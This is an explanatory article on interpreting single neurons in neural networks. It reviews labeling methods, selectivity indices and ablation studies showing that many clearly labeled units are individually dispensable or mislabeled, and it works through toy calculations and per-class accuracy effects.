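# Single-neuron interpretations that failed to generalize or matter

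## What it means to interpret a single neuron

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the outputs are right, but engineers don't decide what each neuron is for. Researchers interpret a single neuron after training by looking at what makes it active and giving it a label, such as "lamps" or "dog faces". If the labels were reliable, people could read a network part by part, roughly as they read a wiring diagram. Researchers who tested the labels found that some clearly labeled neurons could be removed with little effect on the network's performance, and that some labels fitted only the data used to find them.

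### Neurons, activations and directions

Take a layer of three neurons that receives two numbers, the brightness of the left half of an image and the brightness of the right half. Each neuron multiplies the two inputs by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and then applies a nonlinearity, here the common rule that a negative total becomes zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For an image with brightness 3 on the left and 1 on the right:

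| Neuron | Weights (left, right) | Constant | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A is active when the left side is brighter, B when the right side is, and C when the image as a whole is bright enough. The state of the layer is the list (2, 0, 1). A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons: the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 on this image. Neuron A by itself is the direction (1, 0, 0). The layer has three neurons and endlessly many directions, so anyone who interprets neurons is betting that the meaningful directions happen to lie along the axes. (Under the hypothesis of superposition, which holds that a network packs in more features than it has neurons, many of them could not.)

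Researchers use the word "neuron" for three different objects. In a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, one small set of weights slides across the whole image and produces an activation at every position. The resulting grid is called a feature map, and researchers usually count the whole map as one neuron, or unit. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examined networks whose last convolutional layer had 256 units. Each was a grid of 13 by 13 activations, which a pooling step then shrank to 6 by 6. To measure how active a unit is on an image, researchers have to reduce its grid to one number, usually the maximum or the average.

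Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in a text. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in. Part of this update comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP, which multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. An MLP neuron is one of the numbers just after the nonlinearity. Its value, called its activation, determines how much of one fixed pattern the block adds to the stream.

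Some studies also use the word "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream, which is one entry in the running list. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of work on language models, apply it to a single dimension of any component's output. By their count, a layer of BERT base, an early transformer from Google, has 768 neurons. This broad definition affects what one should expect to find. A nonlinearity acts separately on each MLP neuron and each activation in a feature map, so the network treats those coordinates differently from directions that combine them. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has at most a weak one. Apart from some normalization steps, an engineer could rotate its coordinates and adjust the matrices that read and write it without changing the network's behaviour, even though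 every coordinate would then stand for something else.

### Where labels come from

Neuroscientists used this method on brain cells before it was applied to artificial networks. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single brain cells in anaesthetized cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. Many cells fired most for a slit of light at one particular angle, and turning the slit by five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size, and the experimenters tried many shapes before finding that it responded to a horizontal slit. Researchers came to describe a cell's function by the stimulus that excited it most. Hubel and Wiesel remarked that the approach left out how a cell relates to its neighbours.

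The extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one person and nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces it to a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture, about a fictional surgeon who cuts out the brain cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother and then moves on to grandmothers. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found something fairly close to it in people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. One cell fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and barely, if at all, for the other pictures in a set of 87. But sessions lasted about half an hour, so the researchers could test only a tiny part of everything a person might see. Finding an effective picture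 so quickly also suggested to them that each cell might respond to more than one class of image.

The same experiment needs no surgery in an artificial network, where researchers can measure every neuron at once. By the late 2010s, searching for a neuron's preferred stimulus had become a standard method for studying artificial networks too, according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018).

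The best-known product of that search is the "cat neuron". Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, named the grandmother cell as their inspiration. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network was trained only to reconstruct its input in a compact form. To find a neuron that separated cat faces from everything else, they ran 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures through the network, tried 20 cut-off values for each neuron, and kept the neuron and cut-off that sorted the pictures best. It sorted 74.8% of them correctly; answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Google's public account of the work, wrote that one of the neurons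 had "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats".

Even at its best threshold, the cat neuron misjudged a quarter of the pictures. It was also chosen from many neurons for its score on those same pictures, which tends to inflate the score. The inflation was probably small here, because the best neuron chosen the same way from a copy of the network with random, untrained weights reached only 66.0%. Le and colleagues used the pictures that activated the neuron most to check the label "cat", not to derive it, and warned that such pictures can reflect noise.

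Zhou and colleagues started with the neuron and looked for the concept, using a procedure that most later work resembles. They trained one convolutional network to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and used a second network with the same design that had learned to name objects. For each unit, they collected the top-activating examples, the images on which its activation was highest. To see which part of an image was responsible, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a small patch covered in a different position, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then showed each unit's 60 strongest image segments to paid online workers, who typed in the theme they saw and marked the segments that did not fit. The unit's precision is the proportion of segments that did fit. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision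 above 75%.

The scene network was trained without object labels, but 15 units in its last convolutional stage detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded most to a particular type of lamp. Of the stage's 256 units, 115 matched no object.

### What a label can assert

Someone who labels a unit "lamp" may be describing its activity on the images examined, predicting its activity on other images, or claiming that the network relies on it to process lamps. Each claim can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

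Even describing what a neuron responds to takes more than top-activating examples. Sixty images are 0.03% of a set of 200,000, which is roughly the number Zhou and colleagues used to trace which image regions drove their units. A precision of 100% means that the strongest responses all came from lamps, but it doesn't show how many lamps produce no response or what else produces a moderate one. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for table lamps and 6 for white plates, and the next layer reacts to anything above 5. The top sixty images would show only lamps, and the label would omit the plates, even though the next layer reacts to them too. Numerical scores such as the class selectivity index, which compares a neuron's average response to its favourite class with its response to the rest, at least use all the images.

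Whether a label holds on other data depends on how different those data are. Zhou and colleagues checked their labels on a separate collection of 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and many units located their objects well. But those photographs showed the same 205 kinds of place as the training set. A lamp unit that passes this test might still respond to something else in X-rays or cartoons, just as the cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston might have responded to a picture the researchers didn't have time to show.

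Zhou and colleagues had two findings that suggest the network relies on its object detectors. When they deleted objects from a photograph one at a time, for as long as the network still recognized the scene, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms. They also found that the number of units detecting an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). Both findings concern objects in pictures. Deleting a bed from a photograph removes the signal from every bed-sensitive unit at once, so it cannot show whether the network needs any one of them. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Le and colleagues removed a neuron. Sajjad and colleagues note more generally that methods that match neurons with concepts do not by themselves reveal how much those neurons matter to the model's performance.

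### Removing a neuron

Researchers can test an interpretation of a neuron in an artificial network by ablation, the counterpart of the surgery in Lettvin's story. They fix the neuron's activation at a constant, usually zero or its average over a dataset, and measure how the output changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, warns that zero can be a value the rest of the network never receives in normal use, in which case some of the change comes from the intervention itself.

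Ablation can provide evidence about whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, two properties that are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A toy network illustrates how much the two can differ. Neurons A and B each output 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 when it does not. The output unit adds the two values and answers "cat" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Half the test pictures contain cats, so each neuron's average output is 0.5, and a network that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

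| Threshold | Accuracy, intact | A fixed at 0 | A fixed at its average, 0.5 | A and B both fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.75 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the threshold at 0.75, the network still works without A, because B alone brings the sum to 1 for a cat. By symmetry, it also works without B. The neurons are redundant, since either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, although the network fails if it loses both. With the threshold at 1.75, each neuron is necessary and neither is sufficient. At 1.25, whether A is necessary depends on how we remove it. Fixing A at zero lowers the sum for a cat to 1, which is below the threshold. Fixing it at 0.5 gives sums of 1.5 for cats and 0.5 for other pictures, which are still on opposite sides of the threshold.

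A and B behave identically in every row, fit the same label and carry the same information. Only the threshold differs between rows, and it is downstream of both. Examining what activates A therefore can't show whether the network depends on it.

In a real network, the tests for necessity and sufficiency also require different experiments, because keeping only one group of neurons means removing more than one other neuron. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, runs both tests on the same group. Its "knockout" run tests necessity by ablating only the group, and its "keep-only" run tests sufficiency by fixing the other neurons in the layers under study at their averages.

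Redundancy can also stay hidden until a component is removed. In the toy network B is active all along, but a different backup might contribute almost nothing until A is gone and then take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes such self-repair in transformers and concludes that a component's causal importance depends on which others are still available. Its method removes the main components first and then identifies which of the others have become important.

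If removing one neuron doesn't reduce accuracy, the neuron may have contributed nothing, or other neurons may carry the same signal. To tell which, a researcher has to remove neurons in groups, but a layer of 256 units contains 32,640 pairs and about 10^77 possible subsets. Sajjad and colleagues list several shortcuts, such as clustering similar neurons before ablating them. These are all approximations and can miss the group that matters.

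## Removing class-selective neurons from image classifiers

The researchers who found the cat and lamp detectors did not test whether removing them would make their networks perform worse. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind ran this kind of test on three kinds of image classifier in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They scored each neuron by how much more strongly it responded to one class of image than to others, then removed neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the classifier performed. The score poorly predicted the drop in performance. Later studies tested whether this result reflected a property of selective neurons or came from the score and the method of removal.

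The neurons in question were single units in fully connected layers, where each unit outputs one number, and whole feature maps in convolutional layers.

### The selectivity index

With μmax as a neuron's average activation on its favourite class and μ−max as its average on all the others, the class selectivity index is:

selectivity = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

Morcos and colleagues first averaged each feature map's activations over the whole grid. Their networks' nonlinearity never outputs a negative number, so the class selectivity index runs from 0, for a neuron with the same average on every class, to 1, for a neuron that is active for only one class.

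In an invented example, a network sorts photographs into ten equally common classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Neuron P outputs 9 for every cat and 1 for everything else. Neuron Q outputs 8 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle. The six animal classes tie for Q's highest average, so the index compares one of them with the other nine classes, whose average is (5 × 8 + 4 × 0) / 9 = 4.44.

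| Neuron | μmax | μ−max | Selectivity index | Mutual information with the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, cats only | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 bits |
| Q, all animals | 8 | 4.44 | 0.29 | 0.97 bits |

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Q divides the classes almost in half, so it carries about twice as much information as P, yet its selectivity index is little more than a third of P's. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a neuron with a little information about every class would have a low index, so they repeated their analysis with mutual information.

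### Which removals did damage

They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes; and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They removed a neuron by fixing its activation at zero, and measured the damage as the rise in test loss, which penalizes wrong or low-confidence answers on images not used in training.

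On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Removing selective feature maps from the ImageNet network did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

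The negative relation between selectivity and damage came mostly from the early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated. Removals also did more damage in early layers than in later ones, and selectivity rose with depth in both convolutional networks. These last two patterns became important to the critics.

Mutual information predicted damage little better than the index did, although Morcos and colleagues saw some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Neurons like Q, which the index underrates, therefore can't be the only reason for the weak result. Removing some units still did more damage than removing others. Engineers who shrink networks often choose which feature maps to remove by summing the absolute values of each map's weights, and this sum predicts the damage well. It was unrelated to selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively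 related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread during training. With batch normalization, feature maps were much less class-selective and carried more mutual information, and the networks withstood the removal of units better.

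### Networks that memorize

The paper also measures how much a network depends on single directions of any kind. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". Because nothing in the picture explains such a label, a network can only get it right by memorizing it. After training, they removed increasing numbers of units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Accuracy fell faster in networks that had learned shuffled labels than in networks that had learned true ones. To test directions that combine neurons as well, they added random noise to all units at once, and accuracy again fell more in the memorizing networks. Their explanation is that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern, so a random removal is more likely to affect something the network uses.

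The effect also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy lost accuracy faster under ablation than the five with the smallest gap. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation correlated with test accuracy at 0.914.

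Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made networks robust to the removal of only about as many units as it had switched off. When more were removed, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that storing the same information in several units can protect a network, but that training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate makes necessary.

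From the two halves together they inferred that "highly class selective units may actually be harmful to network performance". They added that researchers may be misled if they study networks through highly selective units or through the input that excites a unit most. The second inference follows fairly directly from the ablations. The first is weaker, because batch normalization changes much more than selectivity, and because removing a unit from a finished network doesn't show how the network would have done had it never learned that unit. (Later experiments trained networks to be less selective in order to find out.)

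Morcos and colleagues said that further work was needed to settle whether selectivity harms or helps. They also stressed that they had tested only class selectivity. A unit that detects vertical edges may ignore every other kind of edge and still respond about equally to cats and trucks, which would give it a class selectivity index near 0. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment by Ukita (2018) in which removing units that strongly preferred one orientation reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks more than removing units that did not.

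### Redundant neurons and mixed layers

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for redundant units in a network small enough for them to test units in pairs. The network had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it recognized 94.6% of MNIST digits.

The network had so few units that removing just one could sharply lower its accuracy. Removing one first-layer unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and disrupted several digits. Another unit was much easier to label, because its removal mainly affected the digit 1, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 11.6 points. Removing a third lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. That unit had probably learned very little, since its incoming weights had barely changed from their random starting values. Removing units in pairs showed that some others were dispensable because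 they had backups. For one pair, the network still recognized more than half of the sixes after losing either unit but misread them after losing both.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed neurons cumulatively because they expected redundancy to mask the effect of single removals. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a clothing image dataset, with 35 to 50 random initializations for each setting. They ranked the neurons by mutual information and, separately, by their own selectivity measure, then removed them in order from one end of each ranking.

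Ranking all the neurons in a network together gave much the same result as Morcos and colleagues found. In the MNIST networks, removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more harm than removing neurons at random. Ranking each layer separately generally reversed the relation, so that removing the informative and selective neurons did the most damage.

A trend that holds within each group can reverse when the groups are pooled, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose three neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and cause damage of 5, 6 and 7 when removed, while three neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and cause damage of 1, 2 and 3. Within each layer, removing a more selective neuron causes more damage, but across all six neurons the correlation between selectivity and damage is about −0.8.

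According to Amjad and colleagues, real networks have this structure because early neurons extract general features that all later layers depend on, while later neurons are more class-specific and often redundant. The last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks had 500 neurons. They had to remove the roughly 250 highest-scoring neurons before the network could no longer classify, although 100 of those were enough for full performance.

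Simpson's paradox explains only part of the apparent conflict with the earlier paper, although Amjad and colleagues concluded that it resolves the conflict. Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlations layer by layer, and they found none in later layers and a negative one in early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Combining data from different layers can't explain those results. The difference may arise because Amjad and colleagues removed neurons in groups, or because Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks. When Amjad and colleagues trained networks with batch normalization, their own layer-by-layer results became inconclusive, and they did not test convolutional networks.

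A replication found the negative relation even in late layers. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) deleted units one at a time from two of the 4,096-unit fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet and VGG-19, both ImageNet classifiers. They compared the change in loss with an index almost identical to the one above.

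| Network | Correlation of selectivity with damage, first fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

Individual deletions hardly registered in layers this large. The median rise in loss was 0.053% in the first fully connected layer of AlexNet. For 597 of the more selective units in that layer, deletion even lowered the loss slightly. On average, it made the network worse at the unit's own category and better at the others. (Damage to single classes is also the subject of a reply to Morcos and colleagues, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018).)

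Kanda and colleagues then deleted many units at once and varied the proportion of selective units among the rest. Accuracy was higher with a mixture of selective and unselective units than with either kind alone, so selective units can be useful as a group even when a single one is expendable. "Unselective" is relative here, since it means below the median selectivity index, which was about 0.9 in AlexNet. They also used only the five images in each category that the networks recognized best, which may have made the networks look more robust than they are.

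### Does the index measure selectivity?

A median of 0.9 suggests that the index may overstate selectivity. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, used invented data to show how the index can mislead. A unit that responds to one image in a class and to nothing else gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a unit that responds to every image in the class. A unit that is strongly active for all classes, but always slightly more active for one, scores 0.06 even though it separates that class perfectly.

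With 1,000 classes, a unit can also score highly for several classes at once, because the average over the other 999 hardly depends on which class is left out. One AlexNet unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. Across the units that Gale and colleagues examined in the same layer, the average score was 0.848 for the highest-scoring class and 0.831 for the second-highest.

Another AlexNet unit seemed to detect Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, and the unit's selectivity index was above 0.9. But the dataset contained 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs. The other 1,182 were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them did not activate the unit.

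A follow-up paper, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), used signal detection measures, which count both the butterflies a unit misses and the other pictures it responds to. At the cut-off that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above the cut-off were not Monarchs, partly because only 1,241 of the 721,536 images were. The unit's separation score at that cut-off was 0.82, which implies that it responded to at least 82% of Monarchs and at most 18% of other images. The unit does carry information about Monarchs, but "Monarch detector" is a poor description because it also responds to tens of thousands of other pictures.

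In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that the follow-up examined had a selectivity index above 0.9, which means almost perfectly selective. Because about two thirds of the units scored this high, the index can't distinguish the few specialized units from the rest.

Gale and colleagues (2019) suggested that these flaws may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found selective units unimportant. They probably explain some of it, but mutual information, which doesn't give a high score to a unit that responds to one image, also predicted damage poorly. Lado and Dobs (2025) give another reason for doubt in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*. They ranked the feature maps of a network trained on faces and objects by four measures of face selectivity, and compared the results with a ranking based on ablation. None of the four agreed well with the ablation ranking. A simple ratio much like the index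 that Gale and colleagues criticized came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.29, and the three more elaborate statistics did worse.

### Selective and active

The index is a ratio, so it also ignores the scale of a neuron's activity. A neuron that averages 0.09 on cats and 0.01 on everything else has an index of 0.8, the same as neuron P, which averages 9 and 1. With similar outgoing weights, though, the first neuron would pass on a hundredth as much signal. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) therefore grouped units by both selectivity and activity in *Much Easier Said Than Done*.

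The researchers used four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class and layer, they divided the units into four bands by selectivity, measured as the plain difference between a unit's average activation on that class and its average on other classes. They then split each band into four by overall activity, giving 16 groups of equal size. They set the activations of one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranked list of guesses.

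Large drops came mainly from removing the group of units that were both the most selective and the most active. Removing that group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average in the network's ranking for pictures of bookcases. Removing neighbouring groups had far smaller effects. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in the other two networks some less selective groups also mattered.

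Hayne and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they sorted single units by selectivity alone, which mixes active selective units with quiet ones and averages a strong effect with a weak one. That is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Hayne and colleagues removed a sixteenth of a layer at a time and measured the damage to one class, whereas Morcos and colleagues removed single units and measured the damage to all classes together. Also, setting an active unit to zero changes the next layer's input more than setting a quiet one to zero, so activity may predict damage partly because of how the units were removed.

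### Zero or the average

Morcos and colleagues removed units by fixing their output at zero, a method they chose after comparing it with fixing each unit at its average. When they removed growing numbers of feature maps from their CIFAR-10 networks, using the average did significantly more damage. This may be because many units are silent on most images. For example, if a tenth of the images are cats, a unit that outputs 10 for cats and 0 for everything else has an average of 1. Fixing it at zero changes its output only for cats, while fixing it at 1 gives it a value it never normally produces.

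Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce the difference in general. In their networks, whether setting a removed neuron's output to zero or to its average did less damage depended on the nonlinearity, the training method and the order of removal. Zero was usually better in the second layer, and the average was sometimes better in the first.

The choice of constant could also affect the correlation between selectivity and damage, because fixing units at zero tends to change selective units' activations less. The table compares the cat unit just described with neuron Q, which outputs 8 for animals and 0 for vehicles. It gives the average squared change in each unit's activation, across all images, from fixing it at a constant.

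| Neuron | Selectivity index | Change when fixed at zero | Change when fixed at its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat unit | 1.00 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Q, all animals | 0.29 | 38.4 | 15.4 |

Fixing the neurons at zero disturbs Q 3.8 times as much as it does the cat unit, compared with 1.7 times when they are fixed at their averages. How much damage a disturbance causes depends on what later layers do with the signal, but some of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 could come from using zero. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods by total damage as they removed more and more maps, so their comparison doesn't settle this.

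Language model researchers have looked for better constants to replace an ablated neuron's activation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the neuron's most common value, which would be zero for the cat unit.

Fixing a component at a constant deletes the information it carried about the input. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The toy network in the previous section, with its threshold at 1.25, was harmed only by spoofing. It failed when neuron A was set to zero but not when A was set to its average, so it didn't need A's information. Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the constant that does the least harm. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to identify which of two people receives something. For the median component,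 the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero and 33.0% as much as the average. These components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the percentages may not carry over to single neurons in image classifiers.

Replacing a unit's activation with the best constant can never do more harm than setting it to zero, because zero is one of the constants available. If zeroing a selective unit barely hurts performance, the trained network can do without that unit's information, provided the other units stay in place. The finding that many highly selective units are individually dispensable therefore doesn't depend on the choice of zero. The claim that unselective units matter more is less secure, since some of the damage from zeroing them may come from spoofing.

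## What overall accuracy hides

Morcos and colleagues judged each removal by the classifier's overall accuracy across all classes. In a network that sorts photographs into hundreds of kinds of place, removing a unit that matters only for bedrooms would barely change that accuracy. Some of the researchers who had found the lamp and building detectors made this point in a 2018 reply. By then they also had an automatic way to label units, which are whole feature maps in convolutional networks.

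### Labels from overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the paid workers who had named each unit's theme with a calculation. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
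2. Enlarge each of the unit's activation maps to the size of the image and mark the area above that threshold.
3. Compare the marked areas with the labeled areas for each concept, across the whole collection.
4. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, provided that the match scores above 0.04.

The score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area that the unit and the concept share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If a unit's marked areas total 500 pixels, lamps cover 400 pixels and the two share 180, the IoU is 180 / (500 + 400 − 180) = 0.25.

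IoU penalizes labels that are too broad as well as labels that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that is active only for pets. The label "animal" would do as well as "pet" on a measure of how much of the neuron's activity a label covers, and "dog" would do as well as "pet" on a measure of how reliably the labeled things activate the neuron. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, while "dog" gets 0.67.

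Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels against 15 strongly activating images per unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Some disagreements were about what the images had in common. For example, raters called one unit a "windows" detector, while its automatic label was a chequered texture.

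### Are neurons special directions?

A good label for a neuron is less impressive if any random mixture of neurons would get one too. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single units with those that scored highest on random directions, which are mixtures of a layer's units, and found both sets equally meaningful. If they were right, the units' labels would reflect the layer as a whole, and interpreting it neuron by neuron would be arbitrary.

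Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer's coordinates. For example, if one unit outputs 10 for a bed and another outputs 10 for a lamp, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with two mixtures, 0.71 × bed + 0.71 × lamp and 0.71 × lamp − 0.71 × bed. The first mixture outputs 7.1 for either a bed or a lamp alone, so neither label fits it. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and recover the original activations.

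They applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and labeled the new coordinates in the same way. The number of different concepts with a matching coordinate fell by 80%, and by less with smaller rotations. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks in an extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. They also retrained the layers above a rotated layer from scratch. The network reached 51.9% accuracy without the rotation and 51.7% with it, so it could use the rotated coordinates about equally well.

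The extended paper also suggests how Szegedy and colleagues could have reached the opposite conclusion. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a random direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. Top images alone can make a random direction look more meaningful than it is.

The rotation test is good evidence that AlexNet's units match human concepts better than random directions do. It provides little evidence about other combinations of units, because a random rotation mixes all 256 units and is easy to beat. A fifth of the concepts still had a match after rotation, which shows that a direction with no special role can pass the 0.04 test. The network's accuracy also didn't depend on having labeled units. A version trained with batch normalization had far fewer labeled units but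 was slightly more accurate, at 50.5% compared with about 50.0%.

### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues addressed the ablation results in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, a small residual network, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed units one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy for each class.

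One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet scene classifier responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Every class has 200 test images, so the overall change is the plain average of the 365 class changes:

| | Change in accuracy | Net loss of correct answers | Contribution to the overall drop |
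|---|---|---|---|
| Youth hostel | −23 points | 46 of 200 images | 0.06 points |
| Bedroom | −15 points | 30 of 200 images | 0.04 points |
| All 365 classes | −0.2 points | about 146 of 73,000 images | 0.2 points |

Two of the 365 classes account for about half of the damage. If removing a unit made the network misclassify every youth hostel image and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by at most 100 / 365 = 0.27 percentage points.

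The bed unit was fairly typical of its layer. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the 256 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on waterfalls, after the removal of a unit that responded to waterfalls. Accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues were responding to a finding by Morcos and colleagues, which they also reproduced. Removing units with a higher class selectivity index lowered overall accuracy less. But it lowered accuracy more on the class it hurt most. The two results are compatible, because a specialized unit affects few pictures but affects them strongly.

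How much a network depends on a single unit also varies with training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained the network with 50% dropout on the feature maps of its last convolutional layer. With dropout, the class most hurt by removing any one unit in that layer lost much less accuracy. Far fewer of the layer's units also matched a concept. Overall accuracy was 2% lower, and single units in the layer before became more important.

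### The worst of 365 classes

When a unit is removed, the largest drop in accuracy among hundreds of classes can be large by chance. The removal slightly changes the network's output on many pictures, which flips some borderline answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If these flips are random, they nearly cancel out in the overall accuracy, but some class will still lose several correct answers.

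A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be if removing a neuron has no special effect on any class and changes a fixed proportion of answers, half of them for the worse. The table gives the typical loss in the worst-hit class for ImageNet and Places. ImageNet has more classes and only 50 test images for each.

| Answers changed by the removal | Places: worst of 365 classes, 200 images each | ImageNet: worst of 1,000 classes, 50 images each |
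|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 6.5 points | 14 points |

On ImageNet, a 10-point loss of accuracy in the worst-affected class amounts to only five pictures, so it could be noise. Larger losses are harder to attribute to noise. In one experiment in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023), removing one unit cut accuracy for guacamole by 84%.

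The Places results are more secure. Noise could lower the worst class's accuracy by 10 points only if removing a single unit changed nearly a quarter of all answers. Noise would also be unlikely to produce the largest drops in youth hostels and bedrooms when a bed unit is removed, or in waterfalls, fountains and hot springs when a waterfall unit is removed. The sizes of the drops are probably a little exaggerated, since the same images were used to pick "youth hostel" as the worst of 365 classes and to measure its 23-point drop.

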